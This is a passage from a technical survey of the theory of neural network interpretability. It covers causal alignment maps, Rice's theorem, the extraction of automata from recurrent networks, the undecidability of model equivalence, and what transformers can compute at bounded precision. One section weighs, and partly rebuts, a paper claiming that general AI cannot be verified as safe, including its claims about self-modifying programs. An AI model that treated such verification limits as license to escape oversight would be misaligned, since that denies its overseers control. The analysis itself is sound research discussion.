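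David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also match what the automaton would have done in other circumstances. He required that the system have parts corresponding to the parts of the automaton's state, and that these parts affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. The labels on the rock describe only what did happen, so they don't meet these requirements.

Swapping activations tests what a network would do if one part had a different value, which is the kind of test Chalmers wanted. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument than Putnam's because it shows that almost any algorithm can pass even a test that requires causal structure.

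Unlike Putnam's argument, which covers ordinary objects, the theorem covers only networks that already perform the task and meet the other conditions, so it doesn't imply that a rock implements anything. In both cases, however, whoever chooses the labels has to know what the algorithm does, as with the waterfall that supposedly plays chess.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The theorem doesn't apply if researchers allow only linear maps. In tests where the right algorithm was known, linear maps distinguished it from its rival. A linear map can still supply some of the computation, but much less than a deep network can. The restriction limits researchers less here than it does with probes. A linear probe can't read a digit that depends on whether two activations are equal, but a researcher can still intervene on it by swapping both activations.

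The objection to linear maps is that some networks may encode variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. A linear map can't separate the positions, because the same symbol lies along the same line wherever it occurs. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have confirmed a nonlinearly encoded variable by intervention. But Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers can't learn how networks encode variables by using a method that assumes a particular encoding.

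Another approach is to require that a map work on new kinds of input. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the randomly initialised 410-million-weight model. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did fairly well. This suggests that the maps for the random model had depended on particular names.

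Geiger and colleagues recommend this approach because a good explanation should help predict behaviour in new situations. For example, a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also solve it with shapes and arrows once they can tell up from down. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would respond to variations of a task, such as a change of currency in a question about prices.

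Success on new inputs of the same kind doesn't settle which algorithm a network runs. In the experiment with three pairs, the items were lists of random numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet the nonlinear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm. The experiment with new names is more encouraging, but it covers one task and one model size, and it didn't test whether a rival algorithm would also have fitted the trained model.

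Researchers could also count a map's complexity against it, as some do with probes. For the 410-million-weight model, maps built from one- or two-layer reversible networks reached 100% later in training, but near-perfect scores throughout training required eight layers. If a trained network needs a much simpler map than a random copy does, that is better evidence that it runs the algorithm than a high score alone. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear maps for Pythia but say they can't justify this formally.

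Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits under some map. With each such map, a researcher can, at least in principle, control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A network may implement many algorithms in this minimal sense, while only a few help predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. On this view, a successful swap experiment supports a claim about control, but a claim about how the network works needs more evidence.

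Méloux and co-workers showed in a separate 2025 paper that, even without such elaborate maps, several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond by asking the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without having to say what that way is.

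The method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks work alike, neither resemblance should be consistently stronger, and the score is close to 1. If each network always resembles its own variants more closely, the score is 0.

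Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 transformers to run each one. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Networks running the same algorithm got high scores, while scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The activations therefore revealed differences in method that the answers alone could not reveal.

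They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different components for the task. An explanation of how a small Pythia model does the task might therefore also apply to a larger one.

The method has to identify the components that don't matter, which can take a lot of compute in large models. It also measures how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's, so two networks that run the same algorithm with different nonlinear encodings could appear to work differently.

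## What follows from the fact that computational models can simulate one another?

An alignment map can itself compute so much of an algorithm that a good fit reveals little about the network. More generally, the value of a tool's finding depends on how the tool's computing power compares with the system's. Computability theory compares machines by which others they can simulate, and the standard general-purpose models can all simulate one another. A powerful enough tool can therefore reproduce anything a network computes. But the same fact implies that, for some classes of network, no tool can answer even simple questions about every member.

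### Machines that run other machines

One machine simulates another if it gets the same results by following the other's steps. In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) describe a very simple machine called an abacus. It has unlimited registers, each of which can hold a whole number of any size. Its four instructions are to stop, set a register to 0, add 1 to a register, and subtract 1 from a register. If a register is already at 0 when the machine tries to subtract from it, the machine jumps to a different instruction, so a program can repeat steps until a register reaches 0.

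The abacus has no instruction for adding two registers, so it adds them by repeatedly taking 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second until the first reaches 0. Multiplication is repeated addition, and programs built up this way can compute everything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine can also simulate the abacus, so the two models compute exactly the same functions. Simulating a Turing machine on the abacus may be extremely slow, though. Adding 3,233 takes 3,233 rounds, and adding a 600-digit number would take more rounds than there are atoms in the observable universe.

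A program is a finite text, so it can be the input to another program. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which takes a description of any Turing machine and an input, and does what that machine would do with the input. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, but with limited memory.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Nobody can prove this, because "procedure" has no exact definition outside models like the Turing machine. The main evidence is that the many very different models proposed since the 1930s turned out to compute the same functions. We don't need the thesis to conclude that a Turing machine can simulate a neural network on a digital computer, because the network is already an ordinary program.

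Some idealised neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning that they can simulate every Turing machine. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1995 proof that a recurrent network with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers can have unlimited digits.

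### What a universal tool can reproduce

If a tool has a network's weights and input, can run any program, and has enough time and memory, it can compute everything the network computes, including the activations at every layer, by doing the network's arithmetic itself. A tool that has only the network's outputs has no such guarantee, because it lacks the weights and input it would need to simulate the network.

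A perfect simulation may explain very little. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) cite the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli's observation that researchers can simulate artificial neural networks completely but would readily admit they don't understand them. The paper also discusses an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running three video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, but Jonas and Kording concluded that such methods might not produce a meaningful understanding of it, however much data researchers had.

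Universality also makes it harder to decide whether to attribute a result to the tool or the network, as in the factoring example. If both are universal, each could in principle compute whatever the other does, so comparing their capabilities can't settle the question.

Two machines are equivalent in this theory if they compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Infinitely many programs can compute the same function. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by the schoolbook method. A perfect imitation of a network's behaviour therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. For example, Sun and Toneva's 600 transformers all did the same task almost perfectly but used six different algorithms.

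Dantsin and Wolpert call a property extensional if it depends only on the function computed, and intensional if it depends on the algorithm. Extensional properties are also commonly called semantic properties. Robustness to small changes in the input is extensional, because all networks that compute the same function are equally robust. Running time is intensional.

### Questions that no tool can answer for every program

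Simulation gives the output for one input at a time, but many important questions are about all inputs, or about whether a program will ever finish. Turing showed that no program can answer the second question, known as the halting problem, in every case.

Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

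Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial semantic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that, for any such property, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof shows that a program that could do this could also solve the halting problem. Take the property "returns the prime factors of every whole number above 1". To find out whether a program *p* halts on an input *w*, write a new program *p*′ that takes a number *n* and does two things:

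1. It runs *p* on *w* and ignores the result.
2. It factors *n* by trying possible divisors in order, and returns the factors.

If *p* halts on *w*, *p*′ always reaches the second step and factors every number correctly. Otherwise, *p*′ gets stuck in the first step and never returns anything. We can write *p*′ without running *p*, by pasting the text of *p* into a template. A tool that could tell whether any given program factors correctly could therefore tell whether *p* halts on *w*. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

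The same proof works for any semantic property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. The second step then runs a program that has the property instead of factoring. If programs that never return anything do have the property, the proof works for the opposite property, and a tool that can decide whether a program has one can also decide whether it has the other.

Limiting the question to programs that always finish doesn't make it decidable. Let *p*″ take a number *n* and run *p* on *w* for at most *n* steps. If *p* has halted by then, *p*″ returns a wrong answer, and otherwise it returns the factors of *n*. This program always finishes, and it is right about every number exactly when *p* never halts on *w*. A tool can test one number after another and will eventually find a mistake if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends.

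Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, many of which are easy to check, such as whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines. It also doesn't directly cover whether a program factors its input while computing something else, because two programs with the same outputs can differ in this. But a similar proof works for whether a particular register ever holds the factors, as long as *p*′ doesn't write to that register until *p* halts.

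### The versions for networks and circuits

Rice's theorem applies to any model whose programs a computer can translate into equivalent Turing machines and back. Dantsin and Wolpert use this to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether it has a given non-trivial extensional property. They represent a recurrent network as an abacus with three extra instructions, which add two lists of numbers, multiply a list by a matrix, and replace negative numbers with 0. An ordinary abacus can simulate these instructions, and the extended abacus can run any ordinary abacus program, so the translation works in both directions.

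The result is correct, but the four original abacus instructions already make the machine Turing-complete, so the instructions that resemble a neural network add nothing to its computational power. A real recurrent network has a fixed number of activations and no unlimited registers, so we can conclude little about such networks from the theorem. Dantsin and Wolpert also note that the theorem does not rule out algorithms that test these properties for restricted classes of network.

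Gurushankar and Grover ask for an account that lets someone fix a circuit, which is closer to what interpretability researchers want. Their circuits have finitely many nodes, each storing one symbol. At every step, a node computes a new symbol from its own symbol, the symbols of the nodes connected to it, and at most one symbol of the input. An intervention changes the function at one node for one step. To reverse engineer a circuit, one must write a short program that takes any target behaviour from a given list and returns the smallest set of interventions that would achieve it. The limit on length rules out a program that merely stores the answer for every possible set of interventions.

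In one example, a signal travels along the diagonal of an *N* × *N* grid of nodes, and the goal is to make it come out at some other node. Changing the nodes on a straight line from that node to the diagonal achieves this. A program that makes these changes needs a number of bits proportional to log *N*, although the grid has *N*² nodes.

However, if nodes can store infinitely many different symbols, no algorithm can produce such a program for every circuit. The proof uses the problem of finding the smallest set of interventions that gives a circuit some behaviour. This set is empty exactly when the circuit already behaves that way. An algorithm that could reverse engineer every circuit could therefore decide a semantic property for every circuit, contrary to Rice's theorem. The result holds even without a limit on the program's length, as long as the program can't test its interventions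 on the circuit.

These circuits can simulate any Turing machine if they have infinitely many symbols, such as all fractions. A circuit with *n* nodes and a finite set of *k* symbols has at most *kⁿ* states, and Gurushankar and Grover show that it is equivalent to a finite automaton. Their impossibility proof doesn't apply to circuits with finitely many symbols.

The proof also depends entirely on how hard it is to find out what a circuit does. It doesn't show how hard it would be to find the right interventions when the circuit's function is already known, as it often is in interpretability research.

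### Extracting a simpler machine

A tool can try to replace a network with a simpler machine and answer questions about the network by examining that machine. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) do this for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of symbols, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They look for a deterministic finite automaton, which starts in one state, moves to a definite next state after each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

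Weiss and colleagues use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which they answer by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, which string it misclassifies. The network can't provide this answer, so they approximate it.

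They divide the network's possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They then look for a string that the rough automaton and the proposed one classify differently, and run the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string to correct it. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split a region into smaller ones and continue.

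The method found the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on randomly generated automata with ten states and three symbols. For one common type of network, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within two seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net" as an address. Another network learned to recognise strings with balanced parentheses and scored 100% on about 44,600 training strings, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling found no such string.

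L* gives each automaton as few states as possible, and it separates two states only if some input leads the network to treat them differently. The automaton's complexity therefore comes from the network's behaviour rather than from the tool, which is an advantage over a large probe or a verbaliser. But two networks that accept the same strings have the same correct minimal automaton even if they work differently inside, so the automaton describes what a network computes without identifying its algorithm.

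Extraction works poorly when a network behaves in a complicated way. For the email network, the method ran out of time after generating a 134-state automaton that did hardly better than chance on the training examples. The extracted automata recognised balanced parentheses up to a depth of eight, but no finite automaton can recognise them at every depth, because it would have to count without limit.

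The method may also stop too early. Every error it reports is real, but the proposed automaton and the rough one can match each other while both are wrong about the network. In one of 54 experiments on random automata, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network badly.

### Checking that the extracted machine is right

Weiss and colleagues suspected that an exact check would be intractable. Such a check is impossible in general for recurrent language models with unlimited precision. These models give a probability for each possible next symbol, including an end marker, and the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and the end marker.

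Chen and colleagues construct a model whose only symbol besides the end marker is *a*. While it produces a string, its hidden units simulate a Turing machine *M* step by step. One output signal changes from 0 to 1 when *M* halts. Until then, another *a* and the end marker each have a probability of ½. After the change, the end marker's probability is *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 0.73.

The proof compares the model built from *M* with a trivial model that always gives probability ½ to *a* and ½ to ending the string, so that a string of *n* *a*'s has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The two models are equivalent exactly when *M* never halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether two models are equivalent could solve the halting problem. The same construction shows that no algorithm can always find the smallest network equivalent to a given one, because the trivial model needs no hidden units.

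The trivial model is so simple that *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) replaces it with a single-state weighted automaton, which assigns probabilities to its moves. At each step, the automaton either stops or produces another *a*, with equal probability. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent language model and weighted automaton, whether the two are equivalent. No algorithm can always compute a distance between them either, because the distance is 0 exactly when they are equivalent.

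The table compares this with other versions of the problem. The results for unweighted automata come from *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020).

| Comparison | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two deterministic automata | Polynomial time |
| Two nondeterministic automata | PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory) |
| Two deterministic weighted automata | Time proportional to the cube of the total number of states |
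| Two recurrent language models | Undecidable |
| Recurrent language model and weighted automaton | Undecidable |
| The same, for strings up to a given length | At least exponential time in the worst case |
| The same, for strings of any length, allowing small differences in probability | Decidable if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 |

The last result has a short proof. Suppose the question is whether any string's probabilities under the model and the automaton differ by more than 0.01. The algorithm checks strings in order until the checked strings make up at least 99% of the total probability under both. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most 0.01 under each, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than 0.01. The proof needs the probabilities to add up to 1, because otherwise the search might never reach 99%. Chen and colleagues show that some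 recurrent models' probabilities don't add up to 1, and that no algorithm can always tell which models' do.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that the approximate question is NP-hard for strings up to a given length, even if the network stores each number in two bits. NP-hard problems have no known efficient solution. But the network in their proof gives all strings of the same length the same probability, so the difficulty comes from the automaton, not the network.

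They conclude that networks can't avoid a trade-off between expressive power and interpretability, which they measure by how hard it is to extract an automaton. That conclusion is reasonable for whole classes of network, but the experiments by Weiss and colleagues show that it need not apply to a particular network. The impossibility proof requires a network that can run any Turing machine in its hidden units. A network trained on a simple language usually doesn't do this, and its automaton may take seconds to find.

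### Does Rice's theorem make a general AI impossible to verify?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that an AI can't be both fully general and verifiably safe. On this account, a general AI must be Turing-complete and able to rewrite itself without restriction. Safety is a semantic property because it concerns what a system does, and it is non-trivial because some programs are safe and others aren't. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is safe.

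Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that a particular system is unverifiable. Someone may still be able to prove that a given program has a given property. For example, a program that divides a whole number above 1 by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a divisor always returns a prime factor. The first divisor it finds must be prime, because any smaller factor above 1 would also divide the original number and would have been found first. The search always ends because every number divides itself. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it holds even if the program is written in a Turing-complete language. Dantsin and Wolpert make a similar point about their own theorem, noting that general limits on program verification haven't stopped people from producing verified software.

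Developers can also design a system so that its behavior is easy to prove things about. Suppose a short outer program runs an arbitrary component for a limited time, shows the user the component's answer if it is one of ten approved sentences, and otherwise shows nothing. Anyone who reads the outer program can prove that users will never see any other sentence, without knowing anything about the component. Gumbau Mezquita discusses restrictions of this kind and counts them as a sacrifice of generality. The system can indeed do less than the component could alone. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI with such limits is still general, which is a question of definition, not computability.

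Two facts support the pessimistic side. First, if a single system is universal, its prompts can act as programs, so no tool can tell for every prompt whether the system will ever produce a certain output. Second, some individual programs have true properties that a given proof system can't establish. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction among the theorems of a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic will never find one, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that formal system can't prove this. Gumbau Mezquita appeals to Gödel's theorems to show that some safe systems will lack a proof of safety, but the theorems don't imply that the system someone wants to build is among them.

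Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any fixed, finite system, but argues that certifying safety across all possible finite hardware is undecidable. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. The same reply applies, because a developer needs to prove only one statement about one design, and many such statements can be proved.

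The paper then represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a new one. It assumes that the new program's function depends only on the old program's function, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also counts a program that never returns anything as unsafe, and assumes that the rule keeps such a program unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The paper concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and predict whether it will still be safe after the next change.

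This conclusion doesn't follow. A rule that replaces every program with one that never returns anything meets all the assumptions. Deciding whether a program's status stays the same under this rule is impossible in general, because it would require deciding whether the original program was safe. But if the program is known to be safe, the prediction is trivial, since it always becomes unsafe. For some other rules, that prediction is impossible in general, so a weaker version of the claim is still true.

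The assumptions also exclude many realistic cases. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function and then compute different functions after the same training step, so the result of training depends on more than the function. The theorem also doesn't apply if developers can prove that their rule never makes a safe program unsafe, for example because it rejects any change without a proof of safety.

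The paper's final theorem is about verifiers that check a finite set of inputs at each stage. For any such verifier that approves correct behaviour, some sequence of programs passes every check and still misbehaves on inputs outside the set. This is a sound warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to tools that read code or weights, because the theorem defines a verifier as something that judges a system only by its behaviour on those inputs. The proof about the smallest divisor, for example, works from the code and reaches a conclusion about every number without running the program on any. A comparable proof for a trained network would be far harder to find, because the optimisation process that produces the weights doesn't also produce a proof.

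## What can a network with bounded precision compute?

The proof that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine requires activations with unlimited digits, because the network stores the machine's tape in those digits. If each activation has a fixed number of bits, the same network is a finite automaton, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. A transformer can also store results in the text it writes. What it can compute therefore depends on its precision, how much it writes, and whether it can find the right place in that text again.

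### A stack in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag, who published the proof in the early 1990s, had to fit a tape of any length into a fixed number of activations. They cut the tape at the machine's head and treated the two parts as stacks, which are lists where symbols can be added or removed only at the top. When the head moves one cell to the right, the network moves the top symbol from the right-hand stack to the left-hand one.

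Each stack is a number *q* that starts at 0. To push a bit *b* onto the stack, the network replaces *q* with *q*/4 + (2*b* + 1)/4. Dividing by four moves the base-4 digits of *q* one place to the right, and adding the second term puts a new digit in front, which is 1 if the bit is 0 and 3 if the bit is 1. The table shows three pushes.

| Step | Calculation | *q* | *q* in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
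| Empty stack | | 0 | 0 |
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Push 1 | 0.4375/4 + 3/4 | 0.859375 | 0.313 |

The top bit is 1 if *q* is at least 3/4 and 0 if *q* is between 1/4 and 1/2. To pop the top bit *b*, the network reverses the push by replacing *q* with 4*q* − (2*b* + 1). Here, 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, which is the value before the last push.

The network reads the top bit by applying its ordinary nonlinear function to 4*q* − 2. This function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves values in between unchanged. The result is 1 if the top bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, because *q* is never between 1/2 and 3/4. In ordinary binary, a stack with a 0 on top of many 1s would be almost the same number as a stack with a 1 on top of many 0s, and no fixed continuous function could separate every such pair.

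Some proofs about transformers rely on this construction. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Bhattamishra and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers are Turing-complete by showing that a transformer can simulate a recurrent network, then citing Siegelmann and Sontag.

### What happens when the digits run out

Each symbol on the stack takes two bits. The standard 16-bit floating-point format, half precision, keeps 11 significant bits, so it can hold five symbols. It can hold six if the top symbol is 0, because the number then begins with a binary zero, which the format doesn't need to store. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits and can hold twelve symbols.

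Suppose a network in half precision pushes six 1s onto an empty stack. After five, *q* is 1 − 1/1,024. The sixth push should give 1 − 1/4,096, but this is halfway between two numbers that the format can represent, and the standard rule rounds it to 1. The top bit still reads as 1. Popping it gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, so the stack never gets shorter, and a program that pops until the stack is empty will run forever.

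Adding activations to a network with bounded precision increases its number of possible states, but that number remains finite. At 32 bits each, the 886 hidden units of Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network have at most 2^28,352 possible states, so the network is a finite automaton.

Networks with the same precision can differ in what they can compute. In a 2018 paper, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav compared two common designs of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. An LSTM updates a stored number *c* to *f* · *c* + *i* · *u*, where *f* and *i* are between 0 and 1 and *u* is between −1 and 1. If all three are close to 1, this adds about 1 to *c*, so the LSTM can count. A GRU updates its number *h* to *z* · *h* + (1 − *z*) · *u*, with *z* between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of *h* and *u*,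 so *h* stays between −1 and 1, and the GRU has no comparable way to count.

A small LSTM trained to recognise strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, with *n* up to 100, was reliable up to *n* = 256. A small GRU trained on the same task made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once *n* passed 38.

A counter uses bits far more efficiently than a stack does, because each extra bit doubles its range. But it also fails once it reaches the limit in the last column below, because adding 1 no longer changes the number.

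| Format | Significant bits | Symbols in a stack | Limit for counting by ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 4 | 256 |
| Half precision | 11 | 5 or 6 | 2,048 |
| Single precision | 24 | 12 | 16,777,216 |

An LSTM with fixed precision is therefore also a finite automaton. But for inputs shorter than the limit, describing it as a machine with a counter is more useful than listing its states.

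### Transformers as shallow circuits

A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so theorists compare it with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem for every length *n* takes a family of circuits, one per length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results in terms of two classes of problem:

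- AC0 contains the problems solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays constant as *n* grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. An AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs.
- TC0 is defined in the same way, but the circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

AC0 circuits can check whether a text contains a given word, but not whether more than half of *n* bits are 1. TC0 circuits can do both, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. TC0 circuits can also multiply two *n*-digit numbers, which AC0 circuits can't. Every problem in TC0 can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that some polynomial-time problem is outside TC0.

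Precision matters because attention computes averages. To weight *n* positions equally, a transformer must give each a weight of 1/*n*, and distinguishing that from zero takes about log₂ *n* bits. Many theorems therefore assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input from one million to two million tokens raises the precision only from about 20 bits to 21.

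The table shows how a transformer's computational power depends on precision and on the number of intermediate tokens it writes. All the results assume a constant number of layers. In soft attention, the kind used in practice, each position gets a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. In average hard attention, the positions with the highest score share all the weight equally.

| Precision | Tokens written | Problems the transformer can solve | Other assumptions | Source |
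|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Exactly those definable in temporal logic with only a "past" operator | Soft attention to earlier positions only, fixed width, no position encoding | Li and Cotterell |
| Constant | At most about log *n* | Only problems in AC0 | Soft attention; width may grow polynomially with *n* | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Logarithmic | At most about log *n* | Only problems in TC0 | Soft attention; width may grow polynomially with *n* | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
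| Logarithmic | About *n* | Only problems solvable in time proportional to *n*² | Average hard attention | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Logarithmic | Polynomial in *n* | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time | Average hard attention | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Logarithmic | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can solve | Soft attention | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

These are upper limits, which a transformer may not reach. If the width grows polynomially, a transformer with constant precision can compute everything in AC0, and one with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding polynomially many blank tokens to the input, instead of increasing the width, gives the same two classes, because the tokens give the transformer more room to work in parallel. With this padding, the kind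 of attention and the width make no difference as long as width times precision is at least on the order of log *n*. With fewer bits than that, a position can't store its own number.

A family of networks can be unrealistically powerful if there are no limits on how it is built. The network for inputs of length *n* could store one extra bit that records whether the *n*th Turing machine halts. The family would then solve the halting problem, although no procedure could produce all the bits. Svete and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a single program with very little memory can construct every network in the family.

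The text a transformer writes extends its power from TC0 to polynomial time, because it lets a computation continue far beyond the depth of the network. To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down each step the machine takes. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote. The precision has to grow because the transformer must pick out one earlier step from all the others.

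In the factoring example, a transformer with logarithmic precision could in principle check in one forward pass that two given primes multiply to a given number, because multiplication is in TC0. If factoring can't be done in polynomial time, as cryptographers assume, no transformer in the fifth row can factor every number, whatever its training. A tool that extracted the factors of arbitrary large numbers from such a transformer's activations would then have to do the factoring itself. But the assumption is unproven, and nobody has even proved that factoring lies outside TC0. The argument also doesn't rule out that a network has memorised the factors of particular numbers.

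### What constant precision leaves out

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves the result in the first row, which comes closest to describing a single forward pass of a real model. Formulas in its logic can express which symbol is at a position or that something was true at some earlier position, and they can be combined with "and" and "not". For example, a formula can express that a text contains an a, later a b, and later still a c, with anything in between.

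An equivalent description uses finite automata that never return to a state after leaving it. Such an automaton can't decide whether a text contains an odd number of 1s, because it would have to switch back and forth between "odd" and "even". It also can't check whether parentheses are balanced, even with a limit on the nesting depth, because the depth returns to zero after every complete group.

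The weakness comes from attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so if there is a smallest positive number, only a limited number of positions can have a weight above zero. For example, if the smallest positive number is 1/256 and anything less becomes 0, attention spread equally over 300 positions gives each a weight of 0. This makes it difficult even to check whether an "a" appeared earlier when there are many a's, but Li and Cotterell found a way to do it with two attention layers. In their example, attention can cover only one position at a time.

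| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an a here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer finds an earlier a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier "both" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer succeeds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at positions 4 and 5, because each has two a's before it and the weights vanish. But only position 3 satisfies "both", so the second layer can find it. The last row is correct at every position. This method can determine whether an a has occurred but not how many have.

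Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of languages and tested them on strings longer than those in training. The models were 100% accurate on the languages that the theorem allows and made some errors on all the others, whatever the learning rate or random seed. This is good evidence that the class describes what transformers learn as well as what they can express, at least for small artificial languages.

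It is less clear which row describes a large model. The model's precision is constant, but 32 bits is more than log₂ *n* for any input of up to four billion tokens, so the logarithmic rows may describe it better at practical input lengths.

### How much one bit matters

The circuit results don't distinguish 8 bits of precision from 16, since both are constant. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) found that a single bit of precision can determine whether a transformer with one layer and one attention head can decide if two strings of *m* bits are equal. Numbers are in fixed-point format, which spaces the possible values evenly. When *m* is odd, (*m* + 1)/2 bits of precision are enough, and one bit fewer is not.

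A counting argument shows why fewer bits can't work. The head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. If each value is a single number, as in the construction, the first string can affect the output only through two numbers, its contributions to the numerator and the denominator.

There are 32 strings of five bits. With two bits of precision, each contribution has at most four possible values, so there are at most 16 pairs of contributions. Two different strings, *y* and *y*′, must therefore make the same pair. The transformer then gives the same answer when it compares *y* with *y* and when it compares *y*′ with *y*, and one of these answers is wrong. With three bits this obstacle disappears, and Chakrabarti and colleagues give a transformer that works. It uses the top of the fraction to compare the first halves of the strings and the bottom to compare the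 second halves.

Engineers often quantise a trained model, or reduce its precision, so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why this can make models less accurate. They cite a study in which BERT's average accuracy on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06% to 79.61% when its activations were limited to 8 bits. The theorem proves that retraining cannot restore an ability that needs more bits than the format has.

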